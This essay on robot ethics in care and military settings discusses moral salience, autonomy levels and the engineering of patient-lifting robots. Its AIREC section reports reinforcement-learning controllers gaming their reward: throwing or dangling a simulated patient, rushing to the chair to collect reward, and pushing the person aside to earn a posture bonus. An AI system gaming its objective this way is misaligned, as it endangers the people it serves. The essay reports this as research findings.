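# Robots that lift, wash, defuse and watch: morally salient situations in hospitals and the military

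## What makes a situation morally salient for a robot

Robots in hospitals, care homes and armed forces do jobs in which an ordinary action, done badly or at the wrong moment, can hurt, humiliate or kill someone. Writers on robot ethics call such situations "morally salient" or "morally charged". *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) gives the examples of hospital robots that lift or bathe patients, and military robots that help with bomb disposal or intelligence gathering.

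A patient on a hospital ward has to move from her bed to a wheelchair. She fell last month, the move frightens her, and she has just said "not yet". A nurse could lift her, or a robot with two padded arms could. Either way, the lift may hurt if an arm goes under a sore shoulder. She may fall, or her gown may ride up while the door to the corridor is open. The lift may also go ahead although she asked to wait, and then somebody has treated her badly even if she is unhurt and stays covered. Leaving her in bed could also harm her, since she may miss a scan or lie in wet sheets.

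A nurse about to lift a patient sees the patient's stiff shoulders, hears "not yet" and knows that it counts. A robot in the same situation registers a force on its arms and perhaps a sound. Those readings affect the lift only if an engineer has designed the robot to respond to them or a person standing by acts on them.

A *morally salient situation* is one in which an action, or a failure to act, can wrong or harm someone, so that moral reasons bear on the choice. Harming someone means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means treating them in a way they have a claim against. A painless lift can wrong a patient without harming them if it overrides their refusal. A *morally salient setting* is a place or sector where such situations are common, such as a ward or a battlefield. A *moral role* is the task of making a choice that depends on moral reasons, such as whether to continue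 a lift after the patient says "not yet". A robot can be in a morally salient situation without having a moral role, as when a nurse makes that choice and the robot only does the lifting.

In moral philosophy, the salient features of a situation are those a person has to notice before she can judge it well. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition have tried to describe rules for noticing them. Particularists, who doubt that general rules can capture good moral judgment, reply that the features that might matter are too many for any manageable set of rules, and perhaps infinite. Engineers of care robots face a similar problem, because somebody has to decide, before the robot reaches the bedside, which of a patient's words and movements will make it stop.

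### Sectors or situations

Writers disagree about how broadly "morally salient" applies. On a narrow reading, it refers to situations in particular sectors. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins list the ones usually named in the literature: healthcare, elder care, childcare, sex and the military. Robots were clearly already in use in some of these sectors when they wrote. Figures they cite from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, show sales of professional service robots rising by 25%, from 32,939 in 2014 to 41,060 in 2015, with defence accounting for 27% of the 2015 total. These figures are now a decade old and don't show how many of the robots ever touch a person.

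The narrow reading is easy to apply, but it covers some robots that pose little danger and leaves out others that could hurt someone. A cart that carries clean linen through a hospital at night is in a listed sector, though it may go for weeks without meeting anyone it could hurt. A robot that fetches and carries in a family kitchen is in none of the listed sectors, but it can knock over a pan of boiling water.

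Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction at Tufts University, takes a broad view of which situations are morally salient in a 2016 chapter on moral competency in autonomous agents. As quoted by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he writes that "any ordinary decision-making situation from daily life" can become a morally charged one, in which the machine faces a dilemma and "any choice of action (or inaction) can potentially cause harm to other agents". On this view, carrying a cup of tea across a room is a neutral task until a toddler stands under the tray.

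Taken literally, Scheutz's wording allows charged situations to arise in many settings but requires each to be a true dilemma, in which every option could cause harm. The frightened patient fits, since lifting her and leaving her could both harm her. A robot arm about to press on her sore shoulder does not fit if it could just as well take her weight lower down, although moral reasons plainly bear on where the arm goes. Scheutz probably did not mean to exclude such cases. Two years earlier, Scheutz and Malle (2014) wrote in *Think and Do the Right Thing* that robots in human societies will inevitably face "morally charged situations, if not moral dilemmas", which makes the dilemma an extreme case within a larger class. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also read him broadly, taking a charged situation to be possible whenever a robot's action or inaction could harm someone.

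They object to this breadth. They complain that nobody has made clear what a "morally salient context" is, and that Scheutz's description is not detailed enough to settle the question, because it leaves open how autonomous the robot is and what counts as harm. If a morally charged situation requires only an autonomous machine that could hurt someone nearby, then industrial robots qualify, and some of them have already injured or killed people. If harm also includes the misuse of personal data, then televisions, phones, fridges and kettles qualify too. Scheutz wants moral reasoning in robots that encounter morally charged situations, so on their account he would have to want it in kettles, a conclusion they call untenable.

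The objection is strong against the definition combined with the demand for moral reasoning, but much weaker against the definition alone. A kettle can scald a child, so a parent who leaves one at the edge of the table has made a choice with moral weight. Only the further claim that the kettle should therefore deliberate sounds absurd. A writer can use the wide reading for situations and the narrow list for settings, and treat the need for moral reasoning separately. Scheutz's critics are still right that autonomy and harm both need spelling out.

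### Injury and other harms

An injury is damage to the body, such as a bruise, fracture or burn. Other harms include distress and the loss of privacy, dignity or control, and an accident report may record none of them. Safety engineering has mostly dealt with injury. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate the privacy risk with a home robot connected to the internet, from which hackers or outside companies could take personal data. They note that people whose data are misused may lose a mortgage or be stalked or blackmailed. In a hospital, a lifting robot that uses cameras to guide its arms may also record the patient half dressed, and somebody has to decide who can see the recording.

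Dignity is harder to define. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that researchers should look past dilemmas to touch and bodily presence. They compare bathing someone, or helping them after a fall, with the use of sex robots. They find the care tasks no less bodily, and say these tasks involve trust and vulnerability that the person may not be conscious of. Elder care already has problems with abuse and lack of consent, and they expect robots to make negotiating touch more complicated. They also cite an experiment in which touching a robot aroused participants in ways the participants had not expected or even noticed. They call this work preliminary and want studies that go beyond a single laboratory visit. Still, the paper partly answers the critics' question about harm, since Scheutz co-wrote it and its concerns extend well beyond injury.

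Loss of control has at least some experimental support as a morally salient feature. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects while software blended its own commands with theirs. The more the software contributed, the weaker the participants' sense of agency, their feeling of being the one who makes things happen. Helpful automation can therefore weaken a user's sense of agency without hurting them. The participants were operating the arm, though, while a patient lying in a robot's arms starts with far less control, and we don't know how strongly the effect would apply to her.

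In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review robots that work with clinicians. They conclude that the main dangers of outpatient, nursing and social robots have less to do with physical injury than with failed communication, inappropriate escalation, privacy, bias and disruption of staff routines. That ranking suits robots that talk, such as the one in the trial they describe for this group, which offered 229 surgical patients education, support and basic triage on the ward. It does not suit a robot that takes a patient's whole weight, because that robot can drop her as well as expose her. The review also concludes that a patient's consent, preferences and tolerance help determine whether a technically feasible action is clinically appropriate. This applies to lifting too, so a lift against the patient's will is a failure even if the robot performs it perfectly.

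### A scale of robot autonomy

Robot autonomy is how much a robot senses, chooses and does without a person directing it at that moment. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) describes a range from teleoperation, in which a person at a distance chooses the robot's movements, to full autonomy. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) separates senses of the term that concern people's involvement while the robot runs from senses that concern their involvement beforehand or how the robot expresses autonomy as it runs. For a patient being lifted by a robot, involvement during the task matters most, because that is when someone can still stop the lift.

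For medical robots, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels, taking their cue from the levels that already existed for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: the robot follows the user's commands, as a teleoperated robot does.
- Level 1: the robot gives some mechanical guidance while the person keeps continuous control.
- Level 2: a person starts a specific task and the robot performs it. A surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go, then monitor the robot as it sews.
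- Level 3: the system generates strategies, a person selects or approves one, and the robot can then work without close oversight.
- Level 4: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- Level 5: the robot needs no human at all. In 2017 a robotic surgeon of this kind was, in their words, "in the realm of science fiction".

Six levels are more than we need for lifting a patient or approaching a bomb. Four are enough if each depends on what the person is doing while the robot moves.

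| Step | What the person does | What the robot does | The frightened patient | Nearest level in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | Chooses the movements from a distance | Reproduces them | A nurse at a console steers both arms | 0 |
| Assisted | Keeps continuous control | Steadies, guides or blocks movements | A nurse guides the arms by hand; the robot bears the weight and limits the speed | 1 |
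| Supervised | Starts the task or approves the plan, watches, and can stop it | Carries out the movements | A nurse presses start and stands by the stop button | 2, 4 and part of 3 |
| Unattended | Sets rules beforehand and checks afterwards | Carries out the task with nobody watching | The robot lifts her while the nurse is in another room | 5 and part of 3 |

Level 3 fits least well, because it depends on who approves the plan and allows that person to look away afterwards. The four-step scale distinguishes situations by whether anyone is watching, since this makes a large moral difference when a patient changes her mind halfway through a lift. Wu and colleagues also use four levels. At their highest level, people authorise the robot through general policy and audit the exceptions, which is close to "unattended".

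The steps also apply to field robots. In *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on driving ground robots over rough terrain, the operator keeps full authority under direct teleoperation, even when the display highlights hazards. In safeguarded driving, the robot can block a command, but it does not infer what the operator wants or generate a corrected path. Safeguarded driving and the next mode, shared control, both count as assisted. The last mode is supervised autonomy.

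Finer scales of autonomy tend to produce disagreements about how to classify similar robots. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts a robot that plans and mills bone while the surgeon watches at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* puts supervised robotic bone milling at level 4. Wu and colleagues list tremor compensation under low autonomy in one part of their review and under assistant autonomy in another. On the coarser scale, bone milling is supervised and tremor compensation is assisted, and the remaining distinctions matter little.

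A robot's level of autonomy can change within a few minutes, and the level that matters morally is the one that applies to the action at hand. A lifting robot might roll to the bedside unattended and then lift under supervision. Wu and colleagues also recommend judging autonomy task by task, but their reasons are that acceptable force and delay vary between kinds of care, and that the same capability can carry very different risks depending on how vulnerable the patient is and whether a person can take over. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* gives the delivery robot as an example of a machine that takes orders at intervals and works without oversight in between, whereas a fully teleoperated robot needs a person throughout.

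A robot with little autonomy can still be in a high-stakes situation. Lee and colleagues graded the autonomy of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Those 42 robots still cut and hold living tissue, and the reviewers warn that autonomy levels are not a complete guide to risk, which depends on the procedure. Similarly, a nurse who steers a robot's every movement from a console can still drop the patient, but there the nurse makes the choices. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that Scheutz's definition seems to assume that the robot itself chooses, and is therefore autonomous. This need not mean full autonomy, however. According to an interview on moral competence in robots that Brown University (2014) published, even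 partly autonomous robots will quickly get into situations that require moral consideration.

Two claims about these situations recur in the literature. The first is that robots become more likely to encounter them as their autonomy rises, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins state in their opening paragraph without argument. The second is that a robot placed in such situations must be able to reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this claim, while *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (Scheutz, 2017) presents the ability as an urgent need.

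## Robots that lift patients: from RIBA to AIREC

Carers and engineers call moving a person from one support to another, such as from a bed to a wheelchair, a *transfer*. Robot builders took up this task early, mainly because it hurts the people who do it. *CART-MPC* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 52% of caregivers reported muscle or joint pain from their work, and attributes the pain to the repetition, awkward postures and heavy lifting that transfers involve. The figure doesn't measure how many had a recorded injury or had to stop working. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024) reports that back pain from transfers causes carers in Japan to leave the job.

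Much of the early work on lifting robots took place at RIKEN, a state-backed Japanese research institute. In *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), RIKEN said that carers lift patients from bed to wheelchair an average of 40 times a day, and called this a major cause of lower back pain. That number needs some caution, because RIKEN's press releases differ and none of the three names a source. *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009) has "several times a day", and *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) gives the same 40 for lifts from a futon on the floor. Still, even a quarter of that number would be ten lifts a day.

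Staff shortages make this worse, because when a carer with a bad back leaves, the ones who stay have more lifting to do. 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Japan's care workforce fell by about 28,000 in 2023, to 2.126 million, its first fall since the country introduced long-term care insurance in 2000. It also cites some estimates that put the shortfall at about 590,000 workers by 2040.

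Even so, Ye and colleagues find that researchers have studied transfers less than feeding, bathing or dressing, partly because the robot arms they usually work with are too weak. They give the example of an arm that can carry 5.2 kg and a patient who weighs 90 kg.

### What happens in a transfer

The difficulty of a transfer depends on how much the patient can do. Someone who can nearly stand starts by swinging her trunk forward from the edge of the bed, which shifts her weight off the mattress and towards her feet. Without enough forward momentum, she drops back onto the bed, which rehabilitation researchers call a "sit-back" failure. Once off the bed, she has to push herself up with her legs while keeping her balance, then turn and lower herself into a chair.

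In *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025), St-Onge, Lalonde and colleagues describe the mobile robot arm and harness they built to help patients stand up. If a patient can stand but might fall, the robot follows her movement without adding force. If her legs are weak, it supports a set share of her weight. If she also has trouble moving forward, it adds a forward pull that fades as she rises, like the pull of a spring. If she can't take part at all, the robot lifts her slowly along a fixed path. The engineers designed this lift for people of up to 205 kg.

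They tested the robot on healthy adults, so we don't yet know how well it suits patients. But its design accounts for the risk of helping too much. St-Onge and colleagues cite studies in which up to 65% of patients who spent a week or more in short-term hospital care developed muscle weakness from lying still. A robot that carries a patient who could have stood up spares the nurse's back but lets the patient's legs weaken.

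If the patient can't help, somebody has to lift her in a sling or in their arms. With arms, human or robotic, the transfer goes roughly like this:

1. The lifter works both arms between the patient and the mattress, under her back and her thighs.
2. The lifter takes her weight and raises her clear of the bed, supporting her trunk and head.
3. The lifter carries her to the wheelchair and turns her to face the right way.
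4. The lifter lowers her into the seat, past the armrests, side bars and footrests.
5. The lifter draws both arms out without dragging her off the seat.

Steps 4 and 5 leave little room for error. A standard Japanese wheelchair seat is 40 cm wide, compared with 46 cm for a Western one.

Leverage makes lifting a patient harder for a machine. The turning force on the lifter's shoulders is the load's weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from them. A 60 kg person held half a metre away exerts about 300 newton metres, and half that at a quarter of a metre. A nurse can lean back or shift her feet to keep her balance, but a robot on wheels needs a heavy or wide base to avoid tipping over while holding the patient.

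### RIKEN's robots

RIKEN's first lifting robot was RI-MAN. Pink Tentacle's blog post *RI-MAN, the soft-skinned robot* (2006) describes a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, 158 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. Silicone skin 5 mm thick covered most of its upper body, with 320 pressure sensors underneath. RIKEN then joined with Tokai Rubber Industries, a maker of rubber parts, to build a stronger robot called RIBA (Robot for Interactive Body Assistance), which had two successors.

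| Robot | Announced | Own weight | Heaviest person it could lift | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIBA | 2009 | 180 kg | 61 kg | Moved a person from bed to wheelchair and back |
| RIBA-II | 2011 | 230 kg | 80 kg | Crouched to lift a person from a futon on the floor |
| ROBEAR | 2015 | 140 kg | 80 kg | Yielded more readily to pressure and stood on a smaller base |

All three had padded arms with touch sensors. Mukai, Hirano and colleagues explain in *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA* that RIBA's sensors gave it feedback during the lift and also picked up the operator's instructions. RIBA-II used separate sensors for these two functions. Rubber sensors on its chest and on one side of its arms measured the forces between the robot and the person it held, while sensors on the other side of the arms took the operator's commands. Other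 sensors in the hands and on the base detected contact with people or obstacles.

That layout gave control to the carer, who could steer RIBA-II by pressing on its arm, while a patient who pressed on the arm from the inside would only change a force reading. If she wanted to stop, her surest way was to tell the carer.

To make ROBEAR gentle, its engineers used motors with very low gearing. This made the joints *backdrivable*, meaning that if the patient's body pushes against the arm, the push travels back through the joint to the motor, and the arm can yield. A highly geared joint resists such a push. ROBEAR also had torque sensors, which measure twisting force. In *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch*, Hornyak also lists cameras, a microphone, 27 axes of movement and a battery that lasted about four hours.

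Hornyak reports that a person still had to guide ROBEAR by the arm or control it from a tablet. The earlier Japanese systems, including RIBA, followed a path that their engineers had preset. A carer adjusted the movement for things like height and did important parts of the job, such as lifting the patient's legs. During RIBA's lifts, a carer also kept a hand on the patient's back and talked to them. On the four-step scale of autonomy, these robots fall somewhere between assisted and supervised.

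They were also far from being products. In 2009 RIKEN hoped to bring robots like RIBA to market in the near future, but two years later it acknowledged that "functional limitations" had prevented this. It planned to test RIBA-II with partner nursing homes, but in 2015 it wrote that no care facility had yet deployed a robot to lift patients. In *Japan's Robear* (2015), the project's leader, Toshiharu Mukai, hoped to commercialise ROBEAR "in the not-too distant future", but he told Hornyak that a commercial robot would have to be much simpler, with two or three motors and a price below ¥50,000, then about $420. RIKEN closed the research centre at the end of March 2015, five weeks after announcing ROBEAR, which ended the project there.

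Size was another obstacle. Benallegue and colleagues describe the RIKEN robots as large, heavy and costly, because lifting a person takes powerful motors and a base that won't tip. They give ROBEAR's footprint as 80 cm by 80 cm and the usual doorway width as 60 cm. RIKEN says ROBEAR could retract its legs to pass through doorways, which conflicts with their description unless RIKEN had wider doors in mind. Ye and colleagues also mention safety concerns and confirm that nobody was actively using the robots in real care by 2025.

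Another, simpler reason is probably that the robot saves very little time if a carer has to steer it, lift the patient's legs and stay until the end. It spares her back, but a care home that is short of staff might not pay much for that, particularly when ordinary commercial lifts can carry about 200 kg.

### Using a machine that can already lift

Later designs avoid the weight problem by using an existing lifting aid to hold the patient. RHP Friends is a humanoid by Kawasaki Heavy Industries and two research organisations, Japan's AIST and France's CNRS. It stands 1.68 m tall and weighs 54 kg, well under half as much as ROBEAR. It pushes a commercial device called the Hug and never holds the patient itself. The patient leans forward on the Hug while a motor raises her. The Hug can support people of up to 100 kg, but its wheels have no motor, so it needs pushing.

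In the transfer that Benallegue and colleagues describe, the robot finds the bed with a depth camera and wheels the Hug up to the patient, who is sitting on the edge. The Hug lifts her on a wireless command. The robot then backs away, turns and pushes her to the wheelchair, and the Hug lowers her into it. Once on the Hug, the patient blocks most of the robot's view, including the wheelchair, so the robot works out its position relative to the bed. The team measured beforehand how hard the robot had to push to move different people. They also planned the path to avoid sudden or sideways acceleration, and added a handrail to keep the robot's arm from touching the patient's face as it let go.

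The team showed this transfer three times a day at a Tokyo robot exhibition in 2023. For unusual jobs, a remote operator could take over, seeing through the robot's cameras and moving its arms with hand-held controllers. The team demonstrated this by having the operator reset a circuit breaker, but only on two of the four days because they were worried about reliability. Phones in the crowd may have disturbed the wireless link that the robot's tracking depended on, and the team had to move an access point closer. The many phones and monitors in a hospital could cause the same problem.

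The switch between autonomous and remote control was manual, made when the patient or a person monitoring the robot requested it. Benallegue and colleagues think remote help is most useful late at night, when few carers are around. But a patient who needs help at night may be confused or half asleep, and remote help then depends on her asking for it or on somebody watching. The Hug also suits only patients who can sit up and lean onto it.

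Hospitals use sling hoists for patients who can't move to a chair on their own. A carer slides a fabric sling under the patient, hooks its straps to an overhead bar, raises the bar and rolls the frame to the chair. Ye and colleagues fitted such a hoist with powered wheels, cameras and a motor that turns the bar. They combined it with a powered wheelchair whose small robot arm does the fiddly work while the hoist supports the patient's weight.

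They concentrated on one step, getting a strap onto its hook. This is hard because the strap can bend in many ways and the bar swings. The arm and the bar take turns moving. At each turn, the software predicts where the strap would end up after each of several possible movements, scores the results, and picks the movement with the lowest score. Part of the score is based on the *linking number*, a measure from knot theory of how far one loop passes through another. A neural network estimates a version of it that rises from 0 to 1 as the strap goes round the hook.

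Ye and colleagues ran 650 trials in all to test the method on five hook shapes, three sling materials and five simulated bodies. They then fastened straps on a real hoist with a manikin in the sling. Each attempt started with the sling already under the person and the strap in the robot's grip. They designed the system for people with severely limited mobility and assumed the person would stay passive throughout. They did not study patients who move or want to help, and leave that to future work.

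### AIREC and the reward for reaching the chair

A project led from Waseda University in Tokyo has returned to the idea of a robot that takes the patient in its arms. Its robot, AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), has a humanoid upper body on a base that can roll in any direction. It has 35 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands, and three each in the head, torso and base.

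Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a controller for it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score from a reward function, and adjusts itself to score higher. They trained it in simulation, with 2,048 copies of the bedroom running at once on a single consumer graphics card, and it reached good performance in about an hour. The simulated patient was a jointed figure made of spheres and cylinders, 155 cm tall, with a mass that varied between 11 and 33 kg.

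Lifting a person is hard to learn this way for several reasons. The program has to coordinate 35 movements, while the patient's body has 15 joints. Learning depends on small random variations, which are harmless in open space but cause collisions when an arm is squeezed between a body and a mattress. The task is also a long sequence of different actions, so a mistake in the grip may only become apparent when the patient is near the wheelchair.

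To find out how much their additions helped, Miller and colleagues also trained a simpler baseline modelled on common practice in the field. Its inputs were the robot's joint positions and the position of its hands relative to the patient. It received reward for bringing the hands to the patient's body, and for bringing the body closer to its place in the wheelchair. The reward for transport did not depend on how the body moved along the way.

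The researchers trained the baseline five times from different random starting points, with the wheelchair some distance away and an obstacle between it and the bed. One resulting robot carried the person upside down by the ankles. Two launched the person overhead and behind. A fourth came closer but flipped the person 360 degrees on the way. Only the fifth completed the transfer. With a nearer wheelchair and no obstacle, the robots typically threw the person, dropped them from one hand into the other, or picked them up by one thigh or the head.

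By the measure they were trained on, these were reasonable attempts. A body that flies towards the wheelchair gets closer to the wheelchair.

A ward sister who asks a nurse to put the patient in the wheelchair also names only a destination. Without being told, the nurse keeps the patient the right way up, holds on until the patient is seated, goes round the bedside table, and slows down before the seat. She wouldn't think of most of these as choices, and she doesn't need a rule against throwing people, because she has been carried herself and knows what the instruction is for. The program has only the score, so an engineer has to build into the score whatever the nurse would have taken for granted.

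The baseline is arguably a weak comparison, since Miller and colleagues built it by removing their own ideas. It also differed from their full method in both its reward and what the program could observe, so the man being carried by his ankles can't be attributed to the reward alone. A simpler experiment in the same paper separates the causes better. The robot had to carry a large ball into a raised box, and the researchers added their changes one at a time. When the robot could observe and earn reward for the position of its whole body relative to the ball, it learned to pick the ball up in both arms, but then threw it. It stopped throwing the ball only when the reward for transport began to depend on staying close to it.

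### Three additions

Miller and colleagues call their first change *Sparse Interaction Edges*. They marked eight points on the robot, from its base to its hands, and five on the person: the shoulders, the thighs and the waist. Each point on the robot has a partner on the person. The program observes the distances between partners and earns more as they shrink. The score for a distance *d* is

score = 1 − tanh(*d* / *k*)

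where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and *k* sets how quickly the score falls off. At zero distance the score is 1, and far away it is close to 0. With only the hands to go by, the baseline tended to grab. With points along the arms and chest as well, the robot learned to gather the person up.

*Interaction Gated Transport* deals with the throwing. The reward for moving the person is multiplied by a gate,

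gate = 1 / (1 + e^((*d* − *d*₀) / *k*))

where *d* is now the largest gap between the robot's hands or lower arms and their partner points on the person, *d*₀ is 30 cm, and *k* sets how sharply the gate closes. At exactly 30 cm the gate is one half. As the robot holds the person closer, the gate approaches 1 and transport earns nearly its full reward. If the robot lets go, the gap widens and the gate falls towards zero, so a flying body earns almost nothing however near it gets to the chair.

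The remaining addition, the *Hinted Object Path*, gives the program a rough route. A reward for approaching the chair favours a straight line, even when that line runs through an obstacle or the side of the chair. The engineers therefore drew a smooth curve for each marked point on the person, with 100 waypoints that the program has to reach in order, each to within 25 cm. The program can still depart from this path. In training it followed the whole path early on and later drifted towards its own route, which still ended in the chair.

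Put together, the reward is

total = closeness + (gate × path) + task

where the task part covers accurate placement, returning the robot to its resting posture, bonuses for success and a penalty for instability. With the additions, the robot carried the person in much the same way after every training run, in both layouts.

Miller and colleagues also revised the task part of the reward. At first, the program earned reward at every moment for how well the person was placed. It learned to rush to the chair so that it could collect reward for longer, and its placement became less precise. The researchers switched to rewarding only the change in placement quality between moments. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the final quality minus the initial quality, so arriving early earns nothing extra. They also stopped rewarding the robot for returning to its resting posture unless the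 person was in place, because it could otherwise earn that reward while pushing the person aside as it withdrew. Because the simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, some controllers made the robot lean on it hard enough to tip a real one.

A nurse avoids all of these mistakes without having a rule for them. The engineers found each one after the program had made it, or by thinking ahead to the real chair, and then changed the reward or the simulation. That works for mistakes they can see or predict. A person hanging by the ankles is obvious on a screen, but pain in a shoulder isn't, and the simulated patient has no nerves, gown or voice.

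Miller and colleagues paired the robot's hands with the person's left shoulder and left thigh, which they say they chose to make the transfer more comfortable. If the frightened patient's sore shoulder is her left one, the reward still draws the robot's hand towards it. A nurse would ask which side hurts, or notice her wince, and take the weight somewhere else. The reward doesn't measure pressure on the person's body, and the program can't detect that she said "not yet".

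To imitate spasms and tremors, they also trained a version of the controller while random forces of 300 to 500 newtons struck the person's chest. The robot learned a tighter hold, with one hand over the shoulder and the person drawn in against its torso. This makes sense during a spasm, when a loose grip could let the person fall. But a patient who is trying to get out of the robot's arms also pushes. A nurse can usually tell the difference, and can ask the patient, but a controller trained this way would probably hold on in both cases.

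### The mannequin in the replica bedroom

After the simulation, the researchers tried the lift on the real AIREC in a replica bedroom with an adjustable hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. The patient was a jointed plastic mannequin in jeans and a jumper. The robot lifted it from the bed, carried it to the wheelchair, put it down and withdrew its arms. It did this with the wheelchair in two positions, both requiring a 90-degree turn. Miller and colleagues believe this is the first time a humanoid has moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention during the transfer.

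They describe the process as unattended, but on the four-step scale it was more likely supervised, since researchers in a laboratory would normally be watching. It was still more autonomous than RIBA, because carers took part in RIBA's lifts.

RIBA was ahead in other respects, although it came seventeen years earlier. It lifted living people weighing up to 61 kg. AIREC lifted a mannequin that was 155 cm tall, the height of a small adult, but weighed 15 kg, about as much as a small child. AIREC's motors limit it to about 35 kg. The team also wrapped the mannequin's wrists and knees loosely together so that its limbs wouldn't complicate the lift.

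The robot also ran open-loop, meaning it did not correct its path in response to how the mannequin moved. The researchers recorded a successful movement in simulation and replayed it on the real machine at a third of the original speed. The bed, wheelchair and mannequin had to match their simulated positions, and even then the results varied and some attempts failed. If a real patient had shifted in its arms, the robot would have continued along the recorded path unless a loss of balance or overloaded joints triggered a safety stop. These stops happened often while the robot was lowering the mannequin into the chair, and the team could not eliminate them.

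Miller and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning to copying a human demonstration because a trained controller can react to a person who moves unpredictably, while a copied movement is fixed. In simulation, their controller did react, and it coped with a range of body weights. It also coped in most cases with heights from 115 to 180 cm, though the shortest figure's feet started on the robot's hand and the tallest barely fitted the wheelchair. But on the real robot they replayed a recording, which is also a fixed movement. The hardware trial shows that the robot's body can perform the lift, but the researchers say it does not validate the full system.

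The researchers had also tried having an expert operator control AIREC through a robotic puppet, a device that transmits the operator's own arm movements. The operator could not lift the mannequin reliably because it kept slipping under its own weight, faster than the operator could react. One operator with one set of equipment is thin evidence, but it suggests that putting a nurse at a console could be riskier than letting the robot do this particular lift autonomously, even though it sounds more cautious.

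### What AIREC needs before it lifts a patient

Miller and colleagues name two barriers to trials with people, motor strength and safety. They estimate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away requires about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, including the weight of the robot's own 25 kg arm. AIREC's motors are rated for 220. The estimate seems to assume that each arm bears the person's whole weight. If the two arms shared it equally, each motor would need about 245 newton metres, which still exceeds its rating. Miller and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem because stronger motors exist. Higher wheelchair seats would also help, because the robot has to compromise between a secure grip and its balance when it reaches down to a standard seat 45 cm from the floor.

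Safety is the harder barrier because a typical neural network comes with no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't cause a dangerous movement. Older methods, which calculate forces from a model of the robot and the person, can offer such guarantees, but only if the model is accurate, and people are difficult to model. Miller and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and point to research on networks whose behaviour engineers can certify. They also recommend limiting the robot's force and making its body yield on contact.

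Above all, they consider it "imperative" that future versions have touch sensors over the whole body. The present controller needs to know exactly where the points on the person are, and a camera can't see them when an arm or a blanket is in the way. RIKEN's robots had touch sensors on their arms from the start, and a carer interpreted what the patient was feeling. AIREC would need the sensors and some way of deciding what a flinch means. According to 凤凰网, the wider project's next target is for its robots to be able to change a nappy by 2030.

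## What lifting a patient involves besides moving a body

AIREC's engineers scored a lift by how the patient's body reached the wheelchair. When a nurse lifts the frightened patient, other things happen that the patient's final position in the chair doesn't show. The nurse sees the patient's face and may notice that one leg is weaker than it was yesterday. The patient finds out whether saying "not yet" makes the nurse stop. If a robot does the lifting instead, it or a person has to provide these things, or the patient goes without them.

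### Two descriptions of the same lift

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) distinguish activities by their purpose. A *goal-directed* activity aims at a result outside itself. One of their examples is an ordinary car journey, which people take to get somewhere. A *practice-oriented* activity is done wholly or largely for its own sake. Someone who runs round a track doesn't want a ride to the finish, and friends who meet for a drink want more than to quench their thirst.

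The distinction comes from an earlier debate about performance-enhancing technologies, to which Santoni de Sio contributed. In surgery, a technology that helps heal the patient serves the purpose of the activity, but in sport, one that helps an athlete win can still spoil what people value in the contest.

Most activities have both kinds of point, and the same behaviour can fit several descriptions. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man moving a handle up and down is also contracting his muscles, pumping water and doing his job. A physiologist and an employer would judge his performance by different standards, and neither would be wrong.

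Lifting, as a goal-directed activity, means raising the patient at a suitable angle, speed and force and setting her down safely in the wheelchair, so that she can get to the toilet or an appointment. A practice-oriented description also includes the patient's vulnerability and her need to learn to trust the carer. During the lift, the carer can make eye contact, talk to her and assess her neurological and physical condition. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think the relationship that forms during lifting has value in itself and that later care depends on it, because a patient has to trust her carers before she will be honest about her symptoms or take her medication.

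Some of these benefits, however, are external results. Spotting a weak leg is useful because a doctor can then treat it, and a hospital could get the same information from a separate examination. The same goes for taking medication. Someone who sees lifting as goal-directed could accept all this and add these benefits to the list of goals. But the hospital couldn't move the patient's experience of being in someone's hands, and finding that person careful, to another appointment. The distinction is therefore not sharp, but it helps separate the parts of a lift that a hospital could replace from the parts it would lose.

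### Why the patient should choose

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both descriptions legitimate, and they don't conclude that a person must always do the lifting. One patient may see a lift as a way of getting out of bed and prefer a machine that lets her do it unaided. Another may see it as a moment of human contact and refuse the robot, even if the robot is safer. Both are reasonable, and no further fact about lifting would show that either has misunderstood it. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would therefore leave the choice largely to the patient, as a matter of self-determination.

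Dignity doesn't settle the choice between a robot and a human carer either. Amanda Sharkey argues that robots can both protect and damage an old person's dignity. A robot won't get tired at the end of a shift and be rude to a patient, but it can't offer her real compassion or understanding. How a patient weighs these differences may depend on whether her carers have been rough or kind.

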